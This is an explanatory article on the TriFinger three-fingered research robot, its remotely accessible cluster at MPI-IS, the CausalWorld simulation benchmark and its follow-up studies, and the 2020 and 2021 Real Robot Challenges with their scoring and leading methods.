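# CausalWorld and the TriFinger Real Robot Challenges

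## The TriFinger robot and its remote cluster

TriFinger is an open-source, three-fingered robot for research on dexterous manipulation, which means moving and turning objects with several fingers, not just gripping them. A team at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) in Tübingen, Germany, with members from New York University, published the design in 2020. The institute keeps a cluster of these robots, and researchers elsewhere can run programs on them over the internet. With partners, it also made CausalWorld, a simulation of the robot in which researchers can alter the objects and the physics. Between 2020 and 2022, it held three competitions on the real robots.

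### Why robot learning needed a shared machine

In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot's controller learns a task by trial and error instead of being programmed with the movements. If the task is to push a cube across a table to a target, the controller tries out movements, receives a numerical reward that rises as the cube nears the target, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the robot observes (its joint angles, the position of the cube, the target) into its next action. The policy is usually a neural network. Learning it takes a great many attempts, most of them clumsy, so researchers usually run them in a physics simulator, where they can't damage anything.

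A policy that almost always succeeds with the simulated cube may still fail when the cube is heavier, or the table more slippery, than in any training run. Performing well under conditions outside the range met in training is called out-of-distribution generalization. Sim-to-real transfer, which means running a policy trained in simulation on a physical robot, is a hard case because many conditions change at once. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the difficulties: real sensors are noisy and report late, motors respond differently as they warm up, wear changes the friction, dust interferes with the cameras, and no two robots are quite alike. Simulators also model contact badly, especially with soft materials, and pushing a cube depends on contact.

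The usual remedy is domain randomization, which means randomly varying the simulator's properties during training so that the policy tolerates differences. For their own cube-pushing policy, Gürtler and colleagues drew a new friction value for each attempt, added noise to observations and actions, and applied random forces to the simulated cube. They also simulated the delay of 100 to 200 milliseconds between a camera taking a picture and the policy receiving the cube's position. The policy brought the cube to within 2 cm of the target in 95% of attempts in a simulator and 92% on real TriFingers. But performance on the real robots varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed, so the team needed those robots to identify the best of the 20 runs they tried.

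In 2020 few people had such robots. RL researchers could compare methods on shared simulated tasks, but for physical robots Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues (2020), in *TriFinger*, found only isolated successes that nobody could compare or reproduce, since each laboratory had its own set-up. They attributed much of this to cost. Manipulators are expensive and break easily when they hit things, and somebody usually has to stand by to switch them off. The team also called dexterous manipulation an open problem in 2020, but Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *FINGR*, a real robot hand that turns the layers of a Rubik's cube with about 99% success over 300 attempts.

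### A finger that gives way

Wüthrich and colleagues modelled the robot loosely on a thumb, index finger and middle finger. Each finger has three joints, enough for the tip to move in any direction, and is roughly three times as long as a human index finger, according to the conference version of their paper. The fingers hang from an aluminium frame over a table, positioned to maximise the region where all three can reach the same object. A controller sends the robot nine torques (turning forces), one per joint, a thousand times a second (1 kHz), and receives the angle, speed and torque of every joint at the same rate. Three cameras stand around the table because the fingers constantly block individual cameras' views of the object. A barrier around the work area keeps the object within reach, so that a long training run doesn't end when the cube slides away. The parts, mostly off-the-shelf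 or 3D-printed, cost about $5,000.

TriFinger is suitable for trial and error mostly because of its gearing. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so robot builders usually put a high-ratio gearbox between motor and joint to trade speed for force. This makes the joint stiff. When something pushes back on the finger, the gearbox absorbs the blow instead of passing it to the motor, and repeated blows can break it. TriFinger's motors turn only nine times for each turn of the joint, so a knock on the fingertip travels back through the transmission and spins the motor, and the finger gives way. This also gives the robot a crude sense of touch, since forces at the tip change the motor current.

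TriFinger costs $1,500 more than D'Claw, another inexpensive three-fingered robot with nine joints, but its low gear ratio gives it much faster joints that survive collisions. D'Claw costs $3,500 and has a gear ratio of 212.6 to 1, which makes its joints hard to push from outside and limits them to 77 revolutions per minute, against TriFinger's 416. The Phantom Manipulation Platform also has three arms of three joints each, but at $30,000 it costs about six times as much as TriFinger. According to Wüthrich and colleagues, D'Claw and the Phantom platform both have a much smaller region in which the fingers can work on an object. Commercial robot hands mostly start at €50,000 and need a robot arm to carry them, which is another expensive part that can break.

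Forgiving hardware still needs protection from a half-trained neural network, which may command anything. All commands therefore pass through a back-end, a separate program between the user's code and the motors, and Wüthrich and colleagues describe five checks:

- If commands arrive much too late, the back-end shuts the robot down.
- If the computer itself crashes, the motor electronics notice the silence and cut out.
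- A joint that strays past its permitted angle gets pushed back into range.
- The back-end trims any torque that would overheat a motor. On the institute's own robots the ceiling is 0.396 newton-metres, according to *About the Robot Platform*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' documentation for the 2020 competition.
- Artificial damping slows fingers that move too fast.

Nothing stops the fingers from hitting each other or the table. The hardware can take that.

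To test this, the team trained a policy from scratch on the real robot with DDPG, an off-the-shelf RL algorithm. Each fingertip had to reach a random point in space. Early on, the fingers jerked about and often collided. After 700 attempts of two seconds each, or 23 minutes of robot time, the fingertips came within about 2 cm of their targets. This is good evidence that the robot can withstand learning, but rather weak evidence about manipulation, since the task involves no object. In the same paper, the robot lifts a cube by 20 cm, but with a controller that engineers designed from the physics of grasping, and it draws with a pen by replaying movements that a person had guided by hand. Wüthrich and colleagues say they meant to show what the platform could do, not to advance the state of the art.

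The team had only a little data on durability, which it calls statistically insignificant. A single finger repeating a fast motion in free air ran for 79 days before a belt broke, and in a second test for 72 days before a shell cracked. The team has since improved the shell. Two robots of the sturdier version ran random motions, including collisions, for a week without damage.

### The queue and the history

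A user's program controls the motors indirectly, by adding actions to a queue, and reads observations from a history. A separate record lists the actions the robot carried out, since a safety check may have changed them. To push the cube, the program adds a first action to the queue and then runs a short loop. It requests the observation at time step *t*, waiting if that step has not yet been reached. The policy computes an action from the observation, the program adds it to the queue, and the loop repeats with *t* + 1. No other timing code is necessary. If the policy takes too long and the queue runs out, the back-end stops the robot or, if the user prefers, repeats the last action.

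The same loop runs unchanged in simulation, where the simulated world stands still until the next action arrives. A real cube keeps sliding, and this creates a mismatch with textbook RL. The textbook model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the controller sees the present state, acts on it at once, and so brings about the next state. On a real robot the action for step *t* begins at the very instant the robot takes observation *y*ₜ, so there is no time to base that action on it. The observation can only inform the next action, *a*ₜ₊₁, and by the time that one starts, *a*ₜ has already moved the cube. The solution of Wüthrich and colleagues is to redefine the state as a pair:

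*s*ₜ₊₁ = (*y*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

With this change, the policy's input includes the cube's position one step ago and the push under way. Together these determine what happens next as well as the state in a textbook RL problem would, so standard RL software runs on the robot unmodified.

Few policies need to decide a thousand times a second. A program can run a policy more slowly by adding each action to the queue several times. Gürtler and colleagues ran their cube-pushing policy at 50 decisions a second, so each decision lasted 20 of the robot's cycles.

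### Running a job from far away

Anyone with $5,000 and some skill can build a TriFinger, but Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues (2021), in *Real Robot Challenge*, note that such robots take time and hardware expertise to maintain, and that small differences between copies in different laboratories can spoil a comparison. They therefore hosted the robots in one place and let people send code, much as they would to a computing cluster. The first large use of this system was the competition that began in August 2020. In the launch announcement, Cyber Valley's *From picking up a cube to writing with a pen*, Wüthrich said that most researchers find it very difficult to get access to real robots. Each team was to have more than 100 hours of robot time.

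*Job Submission System*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' guide for current users, describes how to run a job. A researcher with a cube-pushing policy first gets an account, then uploads a small configuration file that says where the code is stored and which e-mail address to notify. After logging in, she types "submit" and receives a job number. When a robot is free, the system copies her code to it and runs the policy for nine attempts. Between attempts, the robot automatically pushes the cube away from the barrier. Jobs for the harder task of lifting the cube have six attempts. In the 2022 competition, a job took about four minutes. Bauer and colleagues describe the choice of robot as random, so a policy cannot rely on the quirks of one machine.

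An e-mail announces the end of the job, and she downloads the results. They include the following:

- a report on whether the hardware worked properly, which she should read first, because after a hardware error the data are probably worthless
- the goal, the total reward and the success or failure of each attempt
- the full record of the joints at 1 kHz, with the raw camera data
- a video of the attempts with the goal drawn in

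She can then improve the policy and submit again, or write a script that does both in a loop, so that the policy learns from the real robot without anyone in the room. This is slow because each user can have only one job at a time and may have to wait up to a minute between jobs. At four minutes per job, she gets fewer than fifteen an hour even when a robot is always free.

Bauer and colleagues counted almost no hardware or software failures in the system over hundreds of hours of use in the first two competitions. This is stronger evidence of durability than the early tests on single fingers, but the competitions used a sturdier version of the robot than the one with published plans.

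### Two versions, and who can use them

The publicly available plans are for TriFingerEdu, while the robots in the Tübingen cluster are TriFingerPros, which Wüthrich and colleagues considered "too complex for open-sourcing". The two have identical motors and software and almost identical geometry, so code written for one should need little change for the other. The Pro is an industrial-grade robot built to run day and night. It has pressure sensors in its fingertips and sits in a closed, evenly lit housing with a high bowl-shaped barrier. The $5,000 price is for the open design, not for a robot in the cluster.

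The reported number of robots in the cluster differs by year. Bauer and colleagues reported eight in 2021. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) reports seven for the 2022 competition, six of which had recorded the training data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' current page, *The TriFinger Robots*, which is undated, again lists eight.

According to that page, outside researchers can still apply to use the robots by sending the institute a short proposal with a rough estimate of how much time they need. Those who would rather have their own robot can follow the online instructions for building a TriFingerEdu.

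## CausalWorld: a benchmark built on interventions

When a policy works in simulation but fails on a real TriFinger, it is hard to tell why, because so much has changed at once. In a simulator, researchers can change one thing and leave the rest alone. Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2021), from MPI-IS, ETH Zurich and Mila in Montreal, built the *CausalWorld* benchmark on this idea. It simulates the TriFinger with a set of toy blocks and lets users set many properties of the scene, from the mass of a block to the strength of gravity. The researchers argued that with earlier benchmarks, nobody could tell how similar two tasks were. For example, it is unclear how much opening a door has in common with opening a drawer, so it is hard to predict how well a robot that has learned only one of them would do the other.

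### Setting a block's mass from outside

Ahmed and colleagues describe the simulation as a structural causal model. Such a model computes each variable from its direct causes and some random noise:

*X*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(direct causes of *X*ᵢ, *U*ᵢ)

The function *f*ᵢ is the mechanism that produces *X*ᵢ, and *U*ᵢ is the noise. For example, if a block is lying on the floor, its position at the next time step depends on its present position, its mass and what the fingers are doing.

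A do-intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others as they are. The intervention do(block mass = 0.1 kg) fixes the mass at 100 grams, whatever it would have been otherwise. The function that computes the block's next position stays the same, but its mass input changes. If the new mass is larger, the same push moves the block less far. The block's colour does not affect its position, so setting the colour to red changes the camera image but not the motion.

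Suppose all the heavy blocks in training happened to be red. A policy that works from images could learn to push red blocks harder, which would fail on a light red block. If training varies mass and colour independently, this shortcut no longer works. Ahmed and colleagues hope that interventions will teach agents to distinguish causal relations from accidental correlations in this way. They say an agent generalizes if it performs equally well after an intervention. It should act exactly as before if a block's colour changes, but it usually has to act differently if the mass changes.

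### Tasks, ranges and the score

In every task the robot must fill a goal shape with blocks, and it has ten seconds per block. The benchmark has eight families of tasks:

- Pushing, Picking, and Pick and Place use one block. The goal lies on the floor, in the air, or on the far side of a fixed obstacle.
- Stacking2 and Towers require blocks exactly on top of one another, two in the first case and any number in the second.
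- Stacked Blocks allows looser arrangements, which are harder to keep stable.
- Creative Stacked Blocks specifies only the bottom and top layers, and the robot has to work out what could hold up the top.
- General uses whatever shape results when the simulator drops some blocks and lets them come to rest.

The score is the share of the goal's volume that the blocks fill. If a cube with 6.5 cm sides is correctly turned but lies 1.3 cm off along one side, the overlap is 5.2 cm long, so the score is 5.2 / 6.5 = 0.8. If the cube is 1.3 cm off in both horizontal directions, the score falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Rotation errors lower the score less. A cube in the right place but turned by 45 degrees, the worst case for a square, still scores about 0.83.

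For each variable, Ahmed and colleagues defined two ranges, space A for training and space B for testing outside the training range. Block mass runs from 15 to 45 grams in A and from 45 to 100 grams in B. Block sides run from 5.5 to 7.5 cm in A and from 7.5 to 9.5 cm in B, and gravity is weaker in B. Because the ranges touch, an average over space B mixes easy and hard cases. A 46-gram block is hardly new to an agent that trained with 44-gram blocks, while a 100-gram block is more than twice as heavy as any it trained on.

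A curriculum in CausalWorld is a schedule of interventions. It fixes which variables change, in which episodes (attempts at the task), and at what moment within an episode. Domain randomization is the special case that draws new random values at the start of every episode. After training, 12 test protocols measure what the agent can cope with:

| Protocol | What changes in each episode | Range |
|---|---|---|
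| P0 | nothing | – |
| P1 | block mass | A |
| P2 | block mass | B |
| P3 | block size | A |
| P4 | block's starting pose | A |
| P5 | goal pose | A |
| P6 | starting pose, goal pose | B |
| P7 | starting pose, goal pose, mass | A |
| P8 | starting pose, goal pose, mass | B |
| P9 | starting pose, goal pose, mass, floor friction | B |
| P10 | all variables | A |
| P11 | all variables | B |

Ahmed and colleagues present the protocols as a way to separate different kinds of generalization, but only P2 draws just one variable's values from space B. If an agent fails at P6, users cannot tell from the score whether the new starting pose (position and orientation) or the new goal caused the failure. They can write the missing tests, since the software lets them change any variable alone.

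### What the standard algorithms learned

Ahmed and colleagues trained agents with three widely used RL algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3. All three are model-free, meaning they improve the policy directly from rewards without learning to predict what the blocks will do. Each agent learned one of four tasks (pushing, picking, pick and place, or stacking two blocks) under one of three curricula. The first curriculum changed nothing between episodes, the second drew a new goal pose from space A each episode, and the third drew new values from space A for every variable. With five random seeds for each combination, this made 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 agents. PPO agents trained for 100 million time steps, and SAC and TD3 agents for 10 million.

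The overlap score can serve as the reward for every task, but no agent learned from it alone. The overlap is zero until the block reaches the goal, so an untrained agent gets no signal that it is making progress. The team therefore wrote a separate reward for each task by hand. The reward for pushing in effect supplied a plan, to reach the block and then push it, which the agents learned to carry out. An agent gains 7.5 points when a fingertip comes 1 cm nearer to the block and 2.5 points when the block comes 1 cm nearer to the goal.

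With this help, the algorithms learned all three single-block tasks, but none learned to stack two blocks. The agents only pushed the lower block into place, so their scores stayed below 0.5. When every variable changed at once, agents rarely learned anything, even after 100 million steps.

In the pushing tests, how well agents handled a change largely depended on whether they had met similar changes in training. Ahmed and colleagues report that agents trained without any changes did well on the unchanged task (P0) and when the block started in a new pose (P4). They attribute the P4 result to exploration, during which the agents had pushed the block all over the floor and so met many poses. These agents did badly when the goal moved (P5), which had never happened in their training. Agents trained with changing goals handled P5 well and otherwise performed much like the first group.

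The team offers two explanations for the failure under full randomization. The agents may have needed more data and training for a much harder problem. Or perhaps no single strategy works for all the values, given that the agents could not observe them. They observed the block's size, pose and speed, but not its mass, the friction or gravity. An agent that can't tell a 15-gram block from a 45-gram one has to start pushing both the same way.

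One way to test the second explanation is to show agents the hidden values. In *Exploring CausalWorld*, a study with Yan Jin at the University of Southern California, Wang (2024) found that including variables such as weight and friction in the observations could make performance worse. This is limited evidence against the second explanation, because Wang gives no figures for the comparison and the study's tasks varied one property at a time. Randomization itself is not the obstacle, since it worked for Gürtler and colleagues' cube-pushing policy.

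### How causal is it?

CausalWorld's main addition is that the experimenter can directly set variables that the agent never sees. In most benchmarks, the agent can affect the world only through its actions. Earlier researchers had also varied simulator properties, but mostly at random. The word "causal" doesn't refer to anything unusual in the physics, since any RL problem can be written as a structural causal model, as Ahmed and colleagues point out.

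The baselines, PPO, SAC and TD3, learn no causal model. They map observations to actions, and the interventions only vary the conditions in which they are trained and tested. Ahmed and colleagues hoped that others would use the benchmark for causal discovery, working out from data which variables affect which, but none of the eight task families requires it. A high score also doesn't prove that an agent has understood anything about causes. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to a group of benchmarks that includes CausalWorld, because they measure success at a task and a memorized policy may succeed. The objection is fair, though space B makes pure memorization less useful. The paper's comparison of benchmarks also lists CausalWorld as having no modified test environment, which seems inconsistent with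 the existence of space B.

Free intervention also conflicts with using the real robot. Ahmed and colleagues wanted both, but they concede that tasks can move from simulation to the real machine only if they are limited to variables the robot can physically act on. A laboratory cannot halve gravity, for example, though it can swap in a heavier cube.

### Policies that see through a camera

The 180 baseline agents received the block's exact position from the simulator, but a real robot has to work it out from camera images. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) studied what makes image-based policies keep working under new, or out-of-distribution (OOD), conditions. They adapted CausalWorld so that only one finger moves.

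The team first trained 240 encoders, neural networks that compress an image of the scene into ten numbers, called a representation. It then froze the encoders and used SAC to train policies that received these numbers along with the finger's joint angles and speeds. It trained 4,800 policies to reach a fixed cube and 960 to push a cube to a goal, then trained the same number again with a penalty on large network weights, for a total of 11,520. Training and evaluating the policies took about 87 years of processor time.

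The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies on only four of those colours. The team could therefore test the policies on colours that only the encoder had been trained on, on colours new to both, on a sphere instead of a cube, and on the real robot. The reaching policies were surprisingly robust. With a sphere in the policies' training colours, every policy tested brought the finger to within 5 cm of it on average. With a sphere in colours new to both the encoder and the policy, almost 70% did. On the real robot, with no fine-tuning and no domain randomization, about 80% of 50 policies came within 5 cm of a green or blue cube. But the team had selected those 50 because it expected them to transfer well, and 5 cm is a generous margin for a cube only slightly wider than that. For pushing, Träuble and colleagues show successful episodes on the real robot but give no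 success rate.

The best predictor of these results was a test of the encoder. The team trained a small network on some colours to read the cube's position and other properties from the encoder's representation, then measured its errors on other colours or on real photographs. Encoders that did well on this test produced policies that coped with similar changes. The test takes about a thousandth of the computing needed to learn to reach the cube, so it is a practical way to choose an encoder. The reward in training was a much poorer guide, because it predicted performance on colours the encoder already knew but not on new ones. Adding noise to the images during encoder training also improved generalisation.

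Disentanglement did not predict generalization. A representation is disentangled when each of its numbers tracks one property, such as the cube's colour or one joint angle, so it resembles the list of variables in a structural causal model. Many researchers had expected disentanglement to make policies more robust. Träuble and colleagues found a weak correlation for reaching, but it disappeared when they compared encoders from which the small network could extract information about the scene equally well. This is strong evidence against that expectation, at least for changes in appearance. The simulated tests altered colour and shape but not mass or friction, so they provide less evidence about whether a causal representation would help with new physics.

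### Adding a causal representation

He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give the agent the causal knowledge that the baselines lack. Their method, CausalCF, uses counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened if something had been different. A pushing agent supplied with CausalWorld acts for 30 time steps. The team then intervenes on the goal and the block's mass, and a neural network learns to predict how the scene develops from the altered start. An internal vector of this network, which the team calls the causal representation, becomes an extra input for a new SAC agent. The new agent trains for 7 million steps, or about 22 hours, with a new goal in every episode. After the first 1.5 million steps, the team updates the vector every 500,000 steps.

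In training on the pushing task, SAC without the extra vector reached a success score of about 0.8, and CausalCF exceeded 0.9. CausalCF also matched or outperformed three simpler variants in 10 of the 12 protocols. A new agent that was given the vector learned from pushing while it learned to pick up a block also scored above 0.9 in training, against about 0.8 without the vector, and did equally well or better in 8 of the 12 protocols.

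He and colleagues conclude that the vector captures causal mechanisms that stay the same across tasks, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Both tallies count ties as successes, and the paper reports no repeat runs with different random seeds. It also doesn't compare the vector with one from an ordinary prediction network, so the gain may come from the extra training data and the help of an expert agent. Since the vector seems to stay fixed between updates, it can hardly contain information about the weight of the block in front of the agent.

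All of He and colleagues' agents did worse when the block started in a new pose. This conflicts with the original baselines, in which Ahmed and colleagues' agents coped well with new starting poses from space A. Both teams used SAC with the same settings, but He and colleagues trained for 7 million steps instead of 10 million.

### Transfer and curricula, four years later

CausalWorld's full title describes a benchmark for "transfer learning", and its design makes curricula easy to build, but Wang knew of no earlier work that had used it mainly to study transfer or curricula. Wang compared three ways of learning to push a block: from scratch, by fine-tuning an agent already trained on an easy version, and through a curriculum that starts easy and gets harder. In separate experiments, Wang randomly varied the block's size, the goal and the block's weight. The weight went up to 0.5 kg, five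 times the maximum in space B. Each learning curve combines ten random seeds.

No method was best in every case. For varying sizes, a two-stage curriculum was best, provided that the switch to the hard stage came neither too early nor too late. For varying goals, fine-tuning was best, and no curriculum raised the final reward. For varying weights, which the agent could not observe, a two-stage curriculum with an early switch was best. Fine-tuning the whole pretrained agent did much worse in this case than training from scratch. Wang suspects that the agent's estimates of future reward misled it when the weight varied, because it had learned them with a single weight.

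Pretraining an agent only to grasp the block also worked. It then learned pushing about as well as an agent pretrained on an easy pushing task, after a tenth of the pretraining time. Learning from camera images failed with each of several kinds of encoder. Wang blames the large number of finger positions and the small size of the fingers in the images, so Träuble and colleagues' success with one finger may not carry over to three.

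### Use since publication

*CausalWorld* appeared as a poster at ICLR 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. The code has changed little since. The last packaged release, version 1.2, dates from 4 October 2020, four days before the preprint appeared, according to Safety CLI's *Causal-world* page. Ecosyste.ms' *CausalWorld* entry dates the last repository update to 1 November 2022, and the final changes mostly fixed bugs and software versions. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems still describes CausalWorld as the more advanced of its two TriFinger simulators, but running it now will probably require some repair work.

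Recent papers make little use of CausalWorld. In *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) used it only for a small check of a measure of how much tasks differ. They made four versions of a task, each with larger blocks, actions and rewards than the last, and moved the robot at random. Three of the measure's four components rose from version to version as intended, but the one for rewards showed no clear trend. Their main experiments used two simpler environments, one with a two-legged walker and the other with a point that moves through a gate. Warrier and colleagues cite CausalWorld but do not use it.

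Searches for newer results may also turn up a different CausalWorld. *Causal-Symbolic Meta-Learning (CSML)* (Zayaan S, 2025) uses the name for a two-dimensional environment in which a model answers questions such as what would happen if a ball's mass doubled. The 91.7% accuracy on interventions in that paper is unrelated to TriFinger.

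## The 2020 and 2021 challenges: any method allowed

In the first two Real Robot Challenges, teams could use any method to move objects to target positions with a TriFinger. Some programmed the movements by hand, some used systems that learned them by trial and error, and several combined the two. The organizers first restricted teams to learning from recorded data in 2022.

Both competitions began with a qualifying round in simulation. The successful teams then sent code to the real robots for two more rounds. According to Real Robot Challenge's *Evaluation*, the organizers ran every team's latest code once a week in 2020 and published a ranking under randomly assigned names such as "ardentstork". At the end of a round they ran each team's final code on the same set of goals, so no team had easier targets. Teams also had to submit a short report, which counted towards the choice of winners,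 according to Real Robot Challenge's *How to Submit Your Final Version*.

The 2021 challenge was an official competition of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but the 2020 challenge was not. The organizers' paper, *A Robot Cluster for Reproducible Research in Dexterous Manipulation* (Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues, 2021), describes both years as part of the conference. However, the official list of accepted competitions for 2020 (NeurIPS, 2020) does not include the challenge, and Cyber Valley's launch announcement doesn't mention NeurIPS. The 2021 list (NeurIPS, 2021) includes "Real Robot Challenge II". Kiela, Caputo and Ciccone chose it and 22 other competitions from 46 proposals (*NeurIPS 2021 Competitions*, 2021).

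### How far off, and for how long

The organizers measured the distance between the object and its goal at every time step and converted it into an error:

*e* = ½ × (horizontal distance / 39 cm + vertical distance / 10 cm)

The 39 cm is the diameter of the work area, and the 10 cm is the greatest height of any goal. A centimetre of vertical error therefore counts about four times as much as a centimetre of horizontal error. If a cube is 3.9 cm off horizontally and 2 cm off vertically, the error is ½ × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15. The reward at each step is the negative of the error, and the score is the sum of the rewards, so a perfect score is zero. An episode on the real robots in 2020 lasted two minutes, or 120,000 steps, so a cube that stayed that far off throughout would score −18,000.

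Since the sum starts with the first step, a slow robot loses points even if it ends up putting the object in the right place. In *Dexterous Manipulation Primitives for the Real Robot Challenge*, Chen, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) describe two goals for which their robot typically finished about 1 cm from the target. It scored −8,676 for the goal 10 cm from the centre of the table and −12,241 for the goal 15 cm from the centre. The second score was lower largely because the longer trip took more time.

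### 2020: a cube, then a thin cuboid

The 2020 challenge ran from August to December. The simulated round and the first real round used a cube with 65 mm sides. The last round used a 20 × 20 × 80 mm cuboid, which is harder to grip. Cyber Valley had announced a more ambitious finale, in which the robot would pick up a pen and write a short phrase such as "I won!".

Every round had four levels of difficulty:

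- Level 1: a random position on the table, which the robot can reach by pushing.
- Level 2: a fixed position 8 cm above the centre of the table.
- Level 3: a random position up to 10 cm high.
- Level 4: a random position up to 10 cm high and a random orientation.

At level 4, the organizers divided the angle between the actual and desired orientations by 180 degrees and averaged the result with the position error. A cube in the right place but a quarter turn off therefore had an error of 0.25. For the cuboid, they compared only the directions of the long axis, because the cameras could not reliably measure rotation around that axis.

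A team's total was the sum of its scores on levels 1 to 4, each multiplied by its level number. Wüthrich and colleagues describe each level's score as an average over episodes, while the Real Robot Challenge's *Details of the Tasks (Phase 3)* specifies the median for the cuboid round.

Seven teams qualified for the real robots and used them for about 250 hours. The organizers then published the recordings. *Real Robot Challenge 2020 Dataset* (Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues) contains 2,856 episodes with the cube and 7,422 with the cuboid, including the weekly evaluations. Each episode takes up around 250 MB, for a total of about 2.6 terabytes. Each record includes several summary measures, so a researcher can download, for example, only the episodes in which the robot lifted the cube at least 5 cm. These measures are necessary because an episode with a nearby goal can earn a high reward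 even if the robot does little.

### Turn, grip, lift

The leading teams of 2020 relied on motion primitives, which are ready-made movements such as "slide the cube to the centre". A state machine, a hand-written set of rules, chose the next movement according to where the object was. Ardentstork, a team from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, won both real rounds this way, as Yoneda, Schaff and colleagues (2021) report in *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge*. After the competition, members of three teams described and compared their methods with two of the organizers. According to their paper, Funk, Schaff and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Structured Policies and Policy Optimization for Real-World Dexterous Object Manipulation*, ardentstork's robot handled a level 4 goal as follows:

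1. It slides the cube to the centre of the work area, where all three fingers can reach it.
2. If the wrong face is on top, it tips the cube over by 90 degrees.
3. It turns the cube on the table until it roughly faces the right way.
4. The program picks a grip, for example one fingertip at the centre of each of three side faces, and searches for a path to the goal along which the fingers could keep that grip. If it finds none within a time limit, it tries another grip.
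5. The fingers take hold and follow the path, without checking the cube's position on the way.
6. The program then looks at where the cube has ended up and adds short straight movements to correct the remaining error.

The search in step 4 uses a rapidly exploring random tree, an algorithm that grows branching paths from the starting pose and keeps only the physically feasible ones. All three teams in the comparison independently arrived at the scripted movements in steps 1 to 3, but they gripped and carried the cube differently.

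The thin cuboid required different movements. Chen and colleagues, a Stanford team that took second place in the cuboid round as "sombertortoise", lowered the fingers beside the object and then pinched it across its short side, with one finger on one long face and two on the other. They rotated it on the table by at most 45 degrees at a time, letting go and gripping it again between turns, so a rotation of 120 degrees took two turns of 45 degrees and one of 30. They also used RL to train a policy that pushed and turned the cuboid in a single movement. It worked in simulation but not reliably on the real robot, so they left it out of their final entry.

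### From the cube to the cuboid

The change of object rearranged the ranking below first place:

| Team | Cube: total score (rank) | Cuboid: total score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| ardentstork | −124,221 (1) | −139,394 (1) |
| troubledhare | −219,182 (2) | −439,233 (6) |
| sombertortoise | −261,123 (3) | −198,016 (2) |
| sincerefish | −285,500 (4) | −347,560 (3) |
| hushedtomatoe | −469,509 (5) | −433,521 (5) |
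| giddyicecream | −488,023 (6) | −548,090 (7) |
| innocenttortoise | – | −403,344 (4) |

Ardentstork won with the cube because of level 4, which counted most toward the total. Its average error there was 0.18, less than half of troubledhare's 0.40. Troubledhare did better on levels 1 and 3, and its weighted total for the first three levels was −24,893, against −38,508 for ardentstork.

With the cuboid, troubledhare seems to have had trouble lifting the object at all. Its level 2 score fell from −4,144 to −42,831. Leaving the cuboid at the centre of the table for two minutes would have scored about −43,500, since its middle would have been 7.25 cm below the goal. Ardentstork scored −4,040 on the same level.

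The table compares how well teams adapted their programs to a new object, with people doing much of the adapting, so it isn't a clean test of which methods generalize. Teams knew what the new object was and could revise their code for it. Ardentstork added a small learned correction to its controller for the cube but not for the cuboid. Chen and colleagues replaced the method that kept the robot's fingers from bumping into the object. The orientation measure also became more lenient. Two teams scored better with the harder object than with the cube, which would be odd if their code had stayed the same.

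### Taking the methods apart

A competition score also mixes up the parts of a method. A team may win because of its grip, its way of carrying the cube or its preparation on the table. Funk and colleagues therefore ran more than 20,000 further experiments on the real robots with the methods that had come first, second and fourth in the cube round. They separated three ways of carrying the cube from three ways of gripping it:

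- Ardentstork's planning controller follows a path worked out in advance.
- Troubledhare's position controller drives each fingertip towards its target, without checking whether the grip will hold.
- Sincerefish's impedance controller makes each fingertip behave as if a spring connected it to a point inside the cube, and it also computes how hard to squeeze.

The team tested all nine combinations of controller and grip on level 4 goals. The cube started 10, 25 or 35 degrees away from the goal orientation, and each combination had 15 attempts at each angle. The team chose starting positions that needed no preparatory turning. The best grip overall was troubledhare's triangle grasp, which places the fingertips on three side faces so that they form an equilateral triangle. With this grip, the controllers compare as follows:

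| Controller | Final orientation error, starting 10° / 35° off | Cube dropped, starting 10° / 35° off |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 26.7° / 37.1° | 0% / 0% |
| Position | 5.0° / 5.0° | 6.7% / 33.3% |
| Impedance | 30.3° / 30.7° | 0% / 6.7% |

The planning controller never dropped the cube in 135 attempts across all grips and starting angles, but it was inaccurate. When the cube started only 10 degrees from the correct orientation, it ended further away. Funk and colleagues suggest that the planner sometimes targeted a point near the goal where the grip would still hold, instead of the goal itself. The position controller was far more accurate in the attempts where it kept hold of the cube, which are the only ones its error figures include. Planning the grip helped most when the cube had to turn a long way. With a starting error of 35 degrees, the position controller dropped the cube in 13.3%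 of attempts with a planned grip, compared with 33.3% with the triangle grasp.

These results weaken the case that ardentstork led at level 4 because of its planner. Funk and colleagues attribute the lead partly to more reliable movements for aligning the cube beforehand, and they think troubledhare's controller could have performed similarly with the same preparation. They recommend that future challenges also score individual components, such as the choice of grip.

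They then tested how much automatic tuning could improve the controllers. Each controller has a few settings, such as how strongly a finger reacts to an error, which the teams had chosen by hand. Bayesian optimization builds a statistical model of how the score depends on these settings and uses it to choose which settings to try next. After 50 rounds, or about 12 hours on a real robot, it had improved all three controllers at level 3. In 20 test attempts each, the average final error fell from 2.15 to 0.53 cm for planning, from 1.43 to 0.48 cm for position control and from 4.07 to 2.15 cm for impedance control. At level 4, only the position controller clearly improved. Even where tuning brought no gain, it roughly matched the hand-chosen settings, so it could at least save people the work of finding them.

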